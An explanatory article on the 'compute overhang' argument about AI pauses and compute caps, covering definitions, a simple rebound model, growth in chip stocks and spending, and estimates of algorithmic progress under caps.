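# Compute overhang: whether AI progress speeds up after a pause or compute cap ends

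## The compute overhang argument and its terms

A compute overhang is the extra compute that developers could quickly use to build more capable AI if a restriction on them ended. People raise it mostly as an objection to pausing AI. A government or a treaty might stop companies from training stronger models for some years, but chips, money and better methods could keep accumulating. If the restriction then lapsed, or somebody secretly broke it, AI might advance faster than it would have with no restriction. The strength of the objection depends on what accumulates, how fast developers can use it, and whether a late, fast advance is worse than an earlier, slower one.

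### Compute, effective compute and takeoff

Compute is the computation used to build and run AI models, or the chips that perform it. Developers create a model in a training run, a very large computation that sets the model's internal parameters. Running the finished model for customers is called inference. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides a company's compute among inference, safety research and capability research. Capability research includes both training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. All three uses compete for the same chips. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent for serving customers.

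The compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to the estimate Gan uses. Effective compute is this compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles its chips and finds a method needing half the compute for the same result has four times the effective compute. Research elasticity measures how strongly research speed responds to research compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, four times the research compute doubles the speed.

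The takeoff period runs from AI that automates AI research work to AI that far exceeds top human experts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it at a year and a half if nobody slows down. Other authors define the period differently. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* starts it at AI that could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks and ends it at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can perform all of them. Its best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times more effective compute than training the AI at the starting point. A stock of chips alone looks modest against that gap. If compute kept doubling every six months through a two-year pause, it would grow sixteenfold, which is a little over one of the four tenfold increases needed.

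A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the size of one training run, the share of compute that goes to research, or the total stock of chips. A pause is a cap set so low that frontier capabilities stop advancing while it lasts.

### Two meanings of overhang

The word "overhang" is older than the policy debate. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagined computing power growing as expected while the algorithms for general intelligence proved very hard to find. Once someone wrote the software, there would be plenty of cheap hardware to run it on, and AIs could copy themselves until they outnumbered people. Bostrom used the idea again that year in *Superintelligence*, when asking how abruptly machine intelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* adds the opposite case, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful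 AI is expensive and stays rare for a while.

Zach Stein-Perlman gave "overhang" its policy meaning in 2023, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. In this sense, overhang is the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. Stein-Perlman suggested measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute.

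Bostrom's overhang is about how many copies of a finished system could run at once, while Stein-Perlman's is about how much stronger the next system could be. A cap can affect the two differently. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run. If so, the chips used for training could run more than a thousand copies, and a rule that limited training runs but let the chip stock grow would widen the gap between the chips available and the chips needed to run a copy. From here on, "compute overhang" has the policy meaning. An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that researchers find during a restriction but cannot yet use at full scale.

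In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) uses "overhang" in almost the opposite sense, to mean problems that have built up for the leading AI companies because their models improve so quickly. Slowing down would shrink these problems.

### The argument, premise by premise

Stein-Perlman argued that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if two conditions hold: the limit suddenly ends or developers evade it, and progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. As an argument against a pause, this is incomplete.

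1. Inputs keep growing under the cap. Chip makers go on selling better chips, investors go on funding data centres, and researchers go on finding better algorithms. A cap on the size of training runs leaves all of this alone. A cap on the total stock of chips does not, and Stein-Perlman points out that some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive, do not fit the argument at all.

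2. The cap ends abruptly. It might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival's "Sputnik moment". A developer might also break it in secret. What matters then is the response window: the time a country has to act between a rival's secret breach and the rival's decisive lead. If a cap loosens gradually, the stock drains gradually. If it holds and nobody can evade it, the stock does no harm.

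3. Developers can use the inputs quickly. Catch-up time is how long a trailing or cheating developer needs to reach a frontier that has stopped. Stein-Perlman expected some friction here, since a training run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if the company did one of 10²⁷ the year before. A pause also costs developers revenue, recruits, data and the help of better AI tools.

4. Progress is then faster than it would have been at the same capability level without the restriction. This is what "rebound" means from here on. It mostly follows from the premises above, though a pause that scared off investors and scattered research teams could leave developers slow even with plenty of chips.

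5. The faster progress adds more danger than the delay is worth. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the usual reason: a month spent with very powerful systems teaches safety researchers and regulators more than a month spent waiting for them.

The argument depends mostly on its last premise, which people who invoke overhang often leave unstated. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that they conflate the claim that a pause does net harm with the much weaker claim that a pause helps less than it first appears to. The first four premises establish only the weaker claim.

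Gan divides the danger from AI into two kinds. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained in building a stronger model. A faster climb to the same capability leaves step hazard unchanged and lowers total state hazard, because fewer months are spent at each level. On this accounting, a rebound does harm by leaving less time for safety research between models, so the stronger claim has to show that this research would achieve enough for the lost time to matter.

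### Faster than what?

"Progress would be faster after the pause" can mean three things, depending on the comparison:

- the speed at the same capability level in a world without the pause, which is the test for rebound;
- the speed just before the pause;
- the level that AI would have reached by the same date without the pause, which is a comparison of position and says nothing directly about speed.

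Gan's model of the takeoff period is simple enough to show all of them. Capability runs from 0, at AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, at AI that dominates top experts in virtually all cognitive tasks. Its speed is

speed = φ × (research compute)^ε

where ε is the research elasticity and φ is how productive the current model makes research. In Gan's scenario φ rises tenfold between 0 and 1, compute doubles every six months, and the climb takes 18 months at full speed. Now add a twelve-month pause at the very start, with ε at 0.5. Chips keep arriving during the pause, and afterwards the company goes back to its usual split of compute.

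Compute quadruples each year, so for any given model, research speed doubles each year. If a company starting today has speed 1, the whole climb takes 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83, units of work (leaving out a constant that cancels). The paused company starts a year later at speed 2 and has the same amount of work to do. It finishes when 2^t reaches 2 + 1.83, or 3.83, which is 1.94 years (about 23 months) from today.

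| Months from the start | Capability, no pause | Capability, twelve-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 23 | past 1 | 1 |

Progress rebounds after the pause. At the restart, the company moves twice as fast as it would have at that level without a pause, and it is still moving 1.35 times as fast when it reaches the top. But at every date after the start, it is behind where it would have been. The year's pause delays the end of the takeoff by about five months and shortens the climb from 18 months to 11. This partly satisfies people who want the most powerful AI to come later. Those who want society to have a long time with each level of AI gain a year at the bottom but lose nearly seven months above it. A commenter under *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed at a similar trade-off, six months gained now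 for three lost later, and recognized that whether it is worthwhile depends on the value of each kind of month.

Comparing the speed of progress after a pause with the speed before it exaggerates the pause's effect, because progress would have accelerated anyway as better models sped up research and compute kept growing. In this example, capability is growing about 38 times as fast at the end of the climb as at the beginning, but it would have been growing 28 times as fast without a pause.

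These numbers illustrate the definitions and are not forecasts. The equation omits algorithms discovered during the pause, which would make the rebound larger, and lost revenue and practice, which would make it smaller. Stein-Perlman graphed the range of possible outcomes. At one extreme, a paused developer resumes at the old rate and stays behind by the full length of the pause. At the other, it catches up to where it would have been without the pause. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not claim to know where.

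### From Bostrom to the pacing debate

Bostrom's overhang came from slow progress in software, not from regulation. OpenAI used the idea as a reason to build AGI sooner. In February 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by its chief executive Sam Altman, held that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. A passage reproduced in the LessWrong forum thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* sorted the possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. It called "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest combination, partly because an early arrival would mean "less of a compute overhang". But the same statement also said that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute.

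Readers in the thread disagreed about what the sentence meant. One thought it was about hardware: if AGI were delayed by ten years, it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Another thought it was backwards because if AGI came very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to scale up, and that room is an overhang. A third later asked why someone worried about overhang would be raising money to make more AI chips.

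Scott Alexander tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the overhang argument in the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He supposed that people can cope with an AI of IQ 200 but not one of IQ 1000, so the time between the two is valuable. If researchers have already found the good algorithms by the time AI reaches IQ 200, further progress requires more compute, and nobody can move from a $100 million computer to a $1 billion one quickly or without being noticed. If they have held back, the IQ 200 AI may find the missing algorithms itself and become smarter on its existing hardware. This argument is about algorithmic overhang, and it counts against a pause only if the pause stops algorithm research. Alexander doubted it because it means giving up time now for time later, and relying on companies and governments to behave well when that time comes.

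That spring an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause. A standard reply was the overhang argument, that companies would afterward be back where they started but with more chips. In the autumn Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Nora Belrose used the overhang argument as part of a broader case against a pause.

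By 2026 much of the argument had moved from pausing to "pacing". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are created within a jurisdiction. They had already published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for doing this internationally. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because safety researchers could learn too little from the models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* uses the premise that late months are valuable, which had previously served as a reason to hurry.

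Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is open to pacing but calls it a "blunder" to halt AI and resume later in a worse position. In an earlier essay, Leicht listed the small size of the present overhang as one sign that AI was going well. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that overhang hardly matters because the acceleration from taking humans out of AI research will be much larger. That acceleration may be larger, but in Gan's equation the two effects multiply, so stored compute that doubles the pace of human researchers also doubles the pace of automated ones.

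Pacing also creates an overhang. Larsen and Dean propose capping capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway speed-up as AI improves AI, by a year. The company's other chips would serve customers during the cap, but could return to research when it ended. If the company in their example went back from 15 percent to 64 percent, its research compute would immediately rise more than fourfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, its research would run about twice as fast, not counting any chips bought during the cap.

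Amodei still rejects an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause as soon as possible, to buy time for a deal with China. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it can without losing. That pace would depend partly on how much compute each side had built up by then.

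## Chips and spending that build up under a cap

Chips a company buys during a cap add to the computing power it can move back into research afterwards. How many it buys depends on performance per dollar, how much factories can make, and how much developers and their backers will spend. All three affect the installed stock of chips, so growth in the stock already reflects growth in them, and multiplying all four together counts the same growth twice.

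### How fast the inputs grow

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes many of the available measurements, counts compute in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a chip takes three months to install, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then. The world's stock tripled during 2025. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found similar growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

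A newer figure, a doubling every nine months, describes sales of new chips rather than the total stock. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while, because in such a young industry one year's sales can exceed all earlier sales combined, but the two growth rates converge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, or a little under sevenfold over the two years.

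Chip sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention signs that growth has continued to slow since 2024, but these signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

The leading developers' compute is growing faster than the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, from 103,000 H100s to 386,000 and then 1.7 million. The six-month doubling in Gan's scenario therefore fits a leading developer better than it fits the world's stock of chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single data centre, which matters for very large training runs, has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

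Performance per dollar improves much more slowly. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so after a two-year pause the same budget would buy about 70 percent more compute. People who worry about overhang have sometimes assumed far more. A reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* supposed that Nvidia would release three generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. At 30 percent a year, it would buy 2.2 times as much. The reader had extrapolated from how fast one gaming card ran trained models, and chips do improve faster at some jobs than at others. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even so, a 64-fold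 gain in three years looks much too high.

The nearest measure of factory capacity is the output of finished chips, which grows by the same 2.5-fold a year. Individual suppliers can grow faster. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the compute it shipped doubled in three months. But one supplier can grow partly by taking business from its rivals, so world output is a better guide to what would build up under a cap. Factory capacity includes memory plants as well as processor plants, since memory now makes up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

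The hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own most of the world's AI chips) have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their AI spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, some of it for leases and power contracts that will pay off only later. AI developers' own spending is growing faster. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

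Much of the future spending is already committed. Anthropic has $895.4 billion of compute commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At its present rate, the company would take more than 22 years to spend that much, so it plans to spend much more per year.

Growth like this would run into limits even without a pause. In June Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further increases would have to come from savings, lenders or investors. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The bigger problem comes when the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, Epoch AI calculates,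 the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Unless that had happened, hardware would build up more slowly during a pause that began at that point than during one that began now.

### What each restriction lets accumulate

Whether chips and spending keep growing under a cap depends on what the cap limits. The table assumes that governments enforce each limit and that people are still allowed to use existing models.

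| Restriction | Installed chips | Performance per dollar | Factory capacity | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of a training run | Keep growing; companies use them for customers, experiments and smaller runs | Keeps improving | Keeps expanding if customers want more | Revenue continues; investors may hesitate |
| Limit on research compute | Keep growing; a larger share serves customers | Keeps improving | Keeps expanding if customers want more | Revenue continues and may rise |
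| Limit on total chips | Stop at the limit | Improves, perhaps more slowly | Little reason to expand | Builds up, or goes into buildings, power and staff |
| Limit on chip production | Grow by the permitted output each year | Improves, perhaps more slowly | Stands still | Builds up, or bids up the price of chips |

A limit on the size of training runs has little effect on hardware. Companies could still keep their chips in use. Epoch AI estimates that a company with a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Research would also continue to use many chips. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of its models.

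A limit on total chips looks like the tightest kind of cap if regulators measure it in computing power. If they count chips instead, owners can add computing power by replacing old chips with better ones. Compute per Broadcom chip rose by about a fifth in the company's latest quarter. A chip limit also leaves companies free to put up buildings and secure electricity while it is in force. Servers account for about 60 percent of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, and a good part of the remaining cost is for things that a chip limit does not cover.

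Under a limit on production, the total stock of chips would still grow because old chips keep working. If a treaty had frozen output at its 2025 level, about 13 million H100s a year, the world's stock would still have grown from 20 million to 47 million in two years. The advantage of limiting production is that factories are slow to replace. Another reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* preferred a pause on chip factories for this reason, arguing that developers could not make up a five-year delay to a large plant as they might make up lost time in software.

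### Whether a pause would dry up demand

The table is based on the assumption that people keep buying chips unless a rule forbids it. LessWrong user RobertM disputes this in *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in 2023 and published in 2024. RobertM argues that developers who may not train larger models need fewer chips. As orders fall, chip makers invest less in designing better chips and build fewer production lines. Investment in research and in the tools for large training runs also falls, and fewer people enter the field. A spike after a pause would be less surprising if the pause held back only one input while the rest grew as before, but RobertM expects nearly all of them to slow together.

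RobertM argued, mainly from the chip shortage of 2023, that manufacturers had been cautious about expanding even in a boom and would be more cautious still if their largest customers cut back. Readers explained the shortage differently. One suggested that there are physical limits to how fast anyone can build chips, and that Nvidia, as a near-monopolist, had reason to produce less and charge more.

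When buyers want more chips than factories can make, losing some buyers shortens the queue and lowers the price but doesn't necessarily reduce output. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent in the first months of that year.

Readers also objected that training is only one use of AI chips, and that people would keep using existing models during a pause, probably more than before. This was largely a prediction in 2023. Josh You and Lynette Bye report in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Sevilla estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens, the pieces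 of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to process them. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, well above the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. Revenue from customers was in effect covering the research chips too, although other costs left the company with an operating loss.

The division of compute between research and customers gives a rough idea of how much demand a pause could remove. According to the latest estimates, the five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) were using about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 38 percent of the 16 million in operation. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers that year. If the other four did the same, frontier research used 19 percent of the world's AI chips. If they instead put 64 percent of their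 compute into capability research, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example, the share would be nearly 25 percent. So even if all of that research stopped, which a limit on run size alone would not cause, at least three-quarters of the chips would keep their present uses, including the systems that choose what people see on Instagram, smaller developers' models and much ordinary cloud business.

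However, RobertM's argument is about new orders, and today's uses are an imperfect guide to those. Chip makers build for the sales they expect several years ahead, and some of those sales depend on models that do not exist yet. Recent revenue growth also came while models were improving quickly, and nobody knows how much of it would continue if they stopped improving. Even if usage held up, profits might suffer because closed models would soon face cheap competition. Models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by only four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026). That competition would hurt developers' budgets, but lower prices could also lead people to use more AI, and hence more chips.

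Weaker orders would also take time to affect the stock of chips. One of RobertM's critics expected existing commitments to delay any cut in hardware research for a few years. Such commitments have become large; Anthropic's come to $895.4 billion, though buyers in trouble may try to renegotiate theirs. Owners also have little reason to switch off existing chips. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so it pays to keep the chips running even at much lower rents. The stock can also grow without growing budgets. If the world had frozen its spending on AI chips at the 2025 level while performance per dollar kept improving by 30 percent a year, the stock would still have tripled in two years.

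For a pause of a year or two, the objection seems stronger than the reply. The reply is more convincing for a long pause, because investors who expected the limit to last would have little reason to pay for frontier AI that could not advance. When a reader assumed that developers' willingness to spend would keep rising throughout a three-year pause, RobertM asked whether it would keep rising for ten years. The reply will also become more convincing if chips become more concentrated. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute, expand a third faster than everyone else, and use about 80 percent within five years. If half of that went to research, a pause would threaten 40 percent of the demand for chips, about twice as much as today.

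### Why chips that serve customers count

If customer demand stays high during a pause, most of the new chips will be busy. They can still be part of an overhang, because developers could switch them from answering customers' questions to running research experiments within a day.

Research computing has also become more like serving customers. Larsen and Dean's category of internal inference includes coding agents, tests of new models, and the practice attempts that a model learns from during training. All of these involve running a model, as serving a customer does. A data centre built to serve customers should therefore suit much of a company's research too, though it would be less useful for a single very large training run if it were small or far from the company's other sites.

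Companies already move large amounts of compute around. OpenAI used more than half of its compute for research in 2024 and about half in 2025. In 2026 xAI, a rival of Anthropic, agreed to rent it the whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The contract gave Anthropic access to those chips without having to build anything.

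When a cap ended, developers would have good reason to make such a switch. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. Each input makes the other more valuable, so a company whose AI researchers have improved wants more chips for them to use. The equation also implies that an extra chip adds more to research progress when research has fewer chips. A company that had cut research from 64 percent of its compute to 15 percent would get about 2.2 times as much progress from one more research chip as it did before the cut. If its research labour had meanwhile become twice as productive, the figure would be 3.2.

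A count of all the world's chips overstates the overhang because chips switched away from serving customers stop earning money, and those customers may have contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the developers would have to outbid other renters. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If a worldwide cap ended everywhere at once, most of the stored-up hardware would therefore be in the United States.

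### A two-year limit on run size

Suppose a developer has chips equivalent to one million H100s when a government freezes the size of the largest permitted training run. The limit lasts two years and then ends in a single day. If customers keep demand high, the company's compute continues to double every six months. If RobertM is right that demand would be weaker, it doubles every year instead.

| | Demand holds up | Demand weakens |
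|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 6 months | 12 months |
| Chips after one year | 4 million | 2 million |
| Chips after two years | 16 million | 4 million |
| Chips added during the limit | 15 million | 3 million |
| Largest possible run, compared with the limit | 16 times | 4 times |
| The same in factors of ten | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Research speed at the restart, compared with the start of the limit | 4 times | 2 times |

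The row for the largest run assumes that the company had been training at the limit and that it devotes the same share of its chips to one run, for the same number of weeks, as before. The last row uses a research elasticity of 0.5 and excludes improvements in algorithms. Because the frontier model has not changed, this row also measures the rebound.

If demand holds up, the company can increase its training compute in one step by as much as it normally would over two years. Its largest run then matches the one it could have done on that date without a cap, though it still lacks the experience of the runs in between. If demand weakens, as in RobertM's reply, the step is only one year's worth of normal growth, and the company has a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had.

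But to halve the growth rate, demand would have to fall enough to cut the number of chips the company adds from 15 million to 3 million, or by 80 percent. Given the queue for chips in 2026 and the commitments that developers have signed, a fall of that size within two years seems unlikely unless investors come to believe that the limit will last. If sales stayed on their present trend, the world's stock of chips would grow nearly sevenfold in two years, which is between the two cases.

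Moving chips from customers to research would add less than the purchases do. If the company splits its compute evenly, as OpenAI did in 2025, giving up every customer would double its research compute, the same increase as six months of normal buying. But under a limit on research compute, most of the company's chips may be serving customers when the limit ends. If it moved them back as in Larsen and Dean's example, from 15 percent in research to 64 percent, and its total compute had also grown 16-fold, research would have 68 times as many chips as on the first day of the limit, or 17 times as many if demand had weakened.

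## Algorithmic progress that continues under a cap

If a law limits the size of training runs, researchers can still look for ways to use the permitted compute more efficiently. They try an idea on a small model, measure how much compute the model then needs to reach a given score, and keep the idea if it saves enough. A cap that forbids frontier runs would still allow many of these experiments.

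Better algorithms affect a fixed limit on operations differently from a strict pause. Under a fixed limit, developers can immediately use a better method in the largest run the law allows, so the strongest legal model keeps improving. This threshold drift weakens the cap while it is in force. Under a strict pause, better methods accumulate unused as an algorithmic overhang, which makes the rebound larger when the pause ends. *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, would let researchers publish techniques that developers would not be allowed to use.

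### How much compute past innovations needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asked how many past innovations could have been developed under a compute cap. Barnett took two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and traced their methods back through the earlier models they built on. The resulting list has 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They include changes to model architecture and data preparation, as well as ways to reduce the compute needed for arithmetic and to split a training run across thousands of chips.

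For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train the models in the original paper. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations. Most of these nine are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers can check that the answer is unchanged without training a whole model. They can still need a lot of hardware for a short time. One method of splitting up training, for example, took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

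| Cap on total operations | Innovations on Barnett's list that fit |
|---|---|
| 10²¹, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2 | 18 of 36 |
| 10²² | 24 of 36 |
| 10²³ | 29 of 36 |
| 10²⁴ | 36 of 36 |

A hardware cap of eight H100s would also have ruled out only about half the innovations. Of the 23 for which Barnett could determine the hardware, 20 needed no more than the equivalent of 100 H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

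A cap on the size of single runs would allow even more than the table suggests, because Barnett's operations cap covers everything a researcher computes in a period, and the totals add together all the runs in a paper. For example, the research behind the Chinchilla scaling laws used slightly more than 10²³ operations, but spread them over many models.

Other features of the study make caps look less effective than they would be. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and the paper that introduces a method often doesn't include the larger tests that later convinced developers to adopt it. The list also excludes the secret methods of closed companies and everything done after pretraining, such as the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ones sooner.

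The more serious problem is that Barnett counted innovations without weighting them by how much each contributed. The Transformer counts as one, and so does training a model to fill gaps in the middle of a text. If the half of the innovations that fit under a cap supplied only a tenth of the total gain, the cap would slow progress a great deal.

The compute researchers use to develop an innovation has also been growing 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that need almost none. If that continued, the median innovation would use 10²⁴ operations by 2028, and a cap at that level might begin to slow algorithmic progress. But researchers may have used more compute only because they had more.

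### Gains that grow with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used estimate. It compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that efficiency roughly tripled each year, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by experiment. They swapped components of a small modern Transformer for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design known as the LSTM, gave only a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

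They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. At a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Errors fall as compute (C) grows, but they fall more steeply for the Transformer. If the old design's error is proportional to C^(−α) and the new design's to C^(−β), with β larger than α, then

efficiency advantage of the new design ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

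The advantage therefore depends on how much compute is used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it is 352-fold at 2023 compute levels. The Chinchilla scaling laws, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, also matter little for small models, but at that scale they reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Including smaller improvements brings the total gain to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

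In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) explains how gains that grow with scale affect the usual measurements of algorithmic progress. Suppose the Transformer's lead over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale. Anyone who measures progress against the LSTM will record a tenfold gain over those years even if nobody improves the Transformer. The growth in compute produced that gain, so a cap that stopped the growth would have prevented it.

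However, the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs they are meant to explain. It also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the role of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For successive years from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in all, again much less than the product of the separate gains. People can keep cleaning and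 selecting text under almost any cap, though Patel and Han warn that filtering the same internet has a limit.

A public contest gives nearly the same rate. Entrants try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as fast as they can on eight H100s, the same hardware Barnett's strict cap allows. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that efficiency at this size has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. So very small experiments still yield gains, although entrants could borrow ideas from laboratories with far more chips, and some of the entrants' tricks work only at this size.

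### Drift under a fixed threshold

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the effective compute of a training run at a fixed cap grows to 3 times its original level after one year, 9 times after two and 27 times after three. To hold effective compute constant, regulators would have to cut the cap to a twenty-seventh of its original level by then, which is one reason some proposals lower their caps over time.

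Newer estimates of the yearly rate are both above and below threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on research from 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about ninefold for the models with the best algorithms, with estimates from 3 to 40. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is tenfold.

The highest figures measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher (2025) tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of several benchmark scores. Between 2023 and 2025, that compute fell 16-fold a year with one averaging method and about 60-fold with another. Scher's final estimate was 20-fold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 200. A commenter called the method unreliable because its results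 for single score levels ranged from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold, but agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Effective compute at a fixed cap after three years | Time until the cap permits ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57× | 3.9× | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 scale | 2.1× | 9.3× | 3.1 years |
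| Ho and colleagues, pretraining to 2023 | 3× | 27× | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10× | 1,000× | 1 year |
| Scher, catching up | 20× | 8,000× | 9 months |

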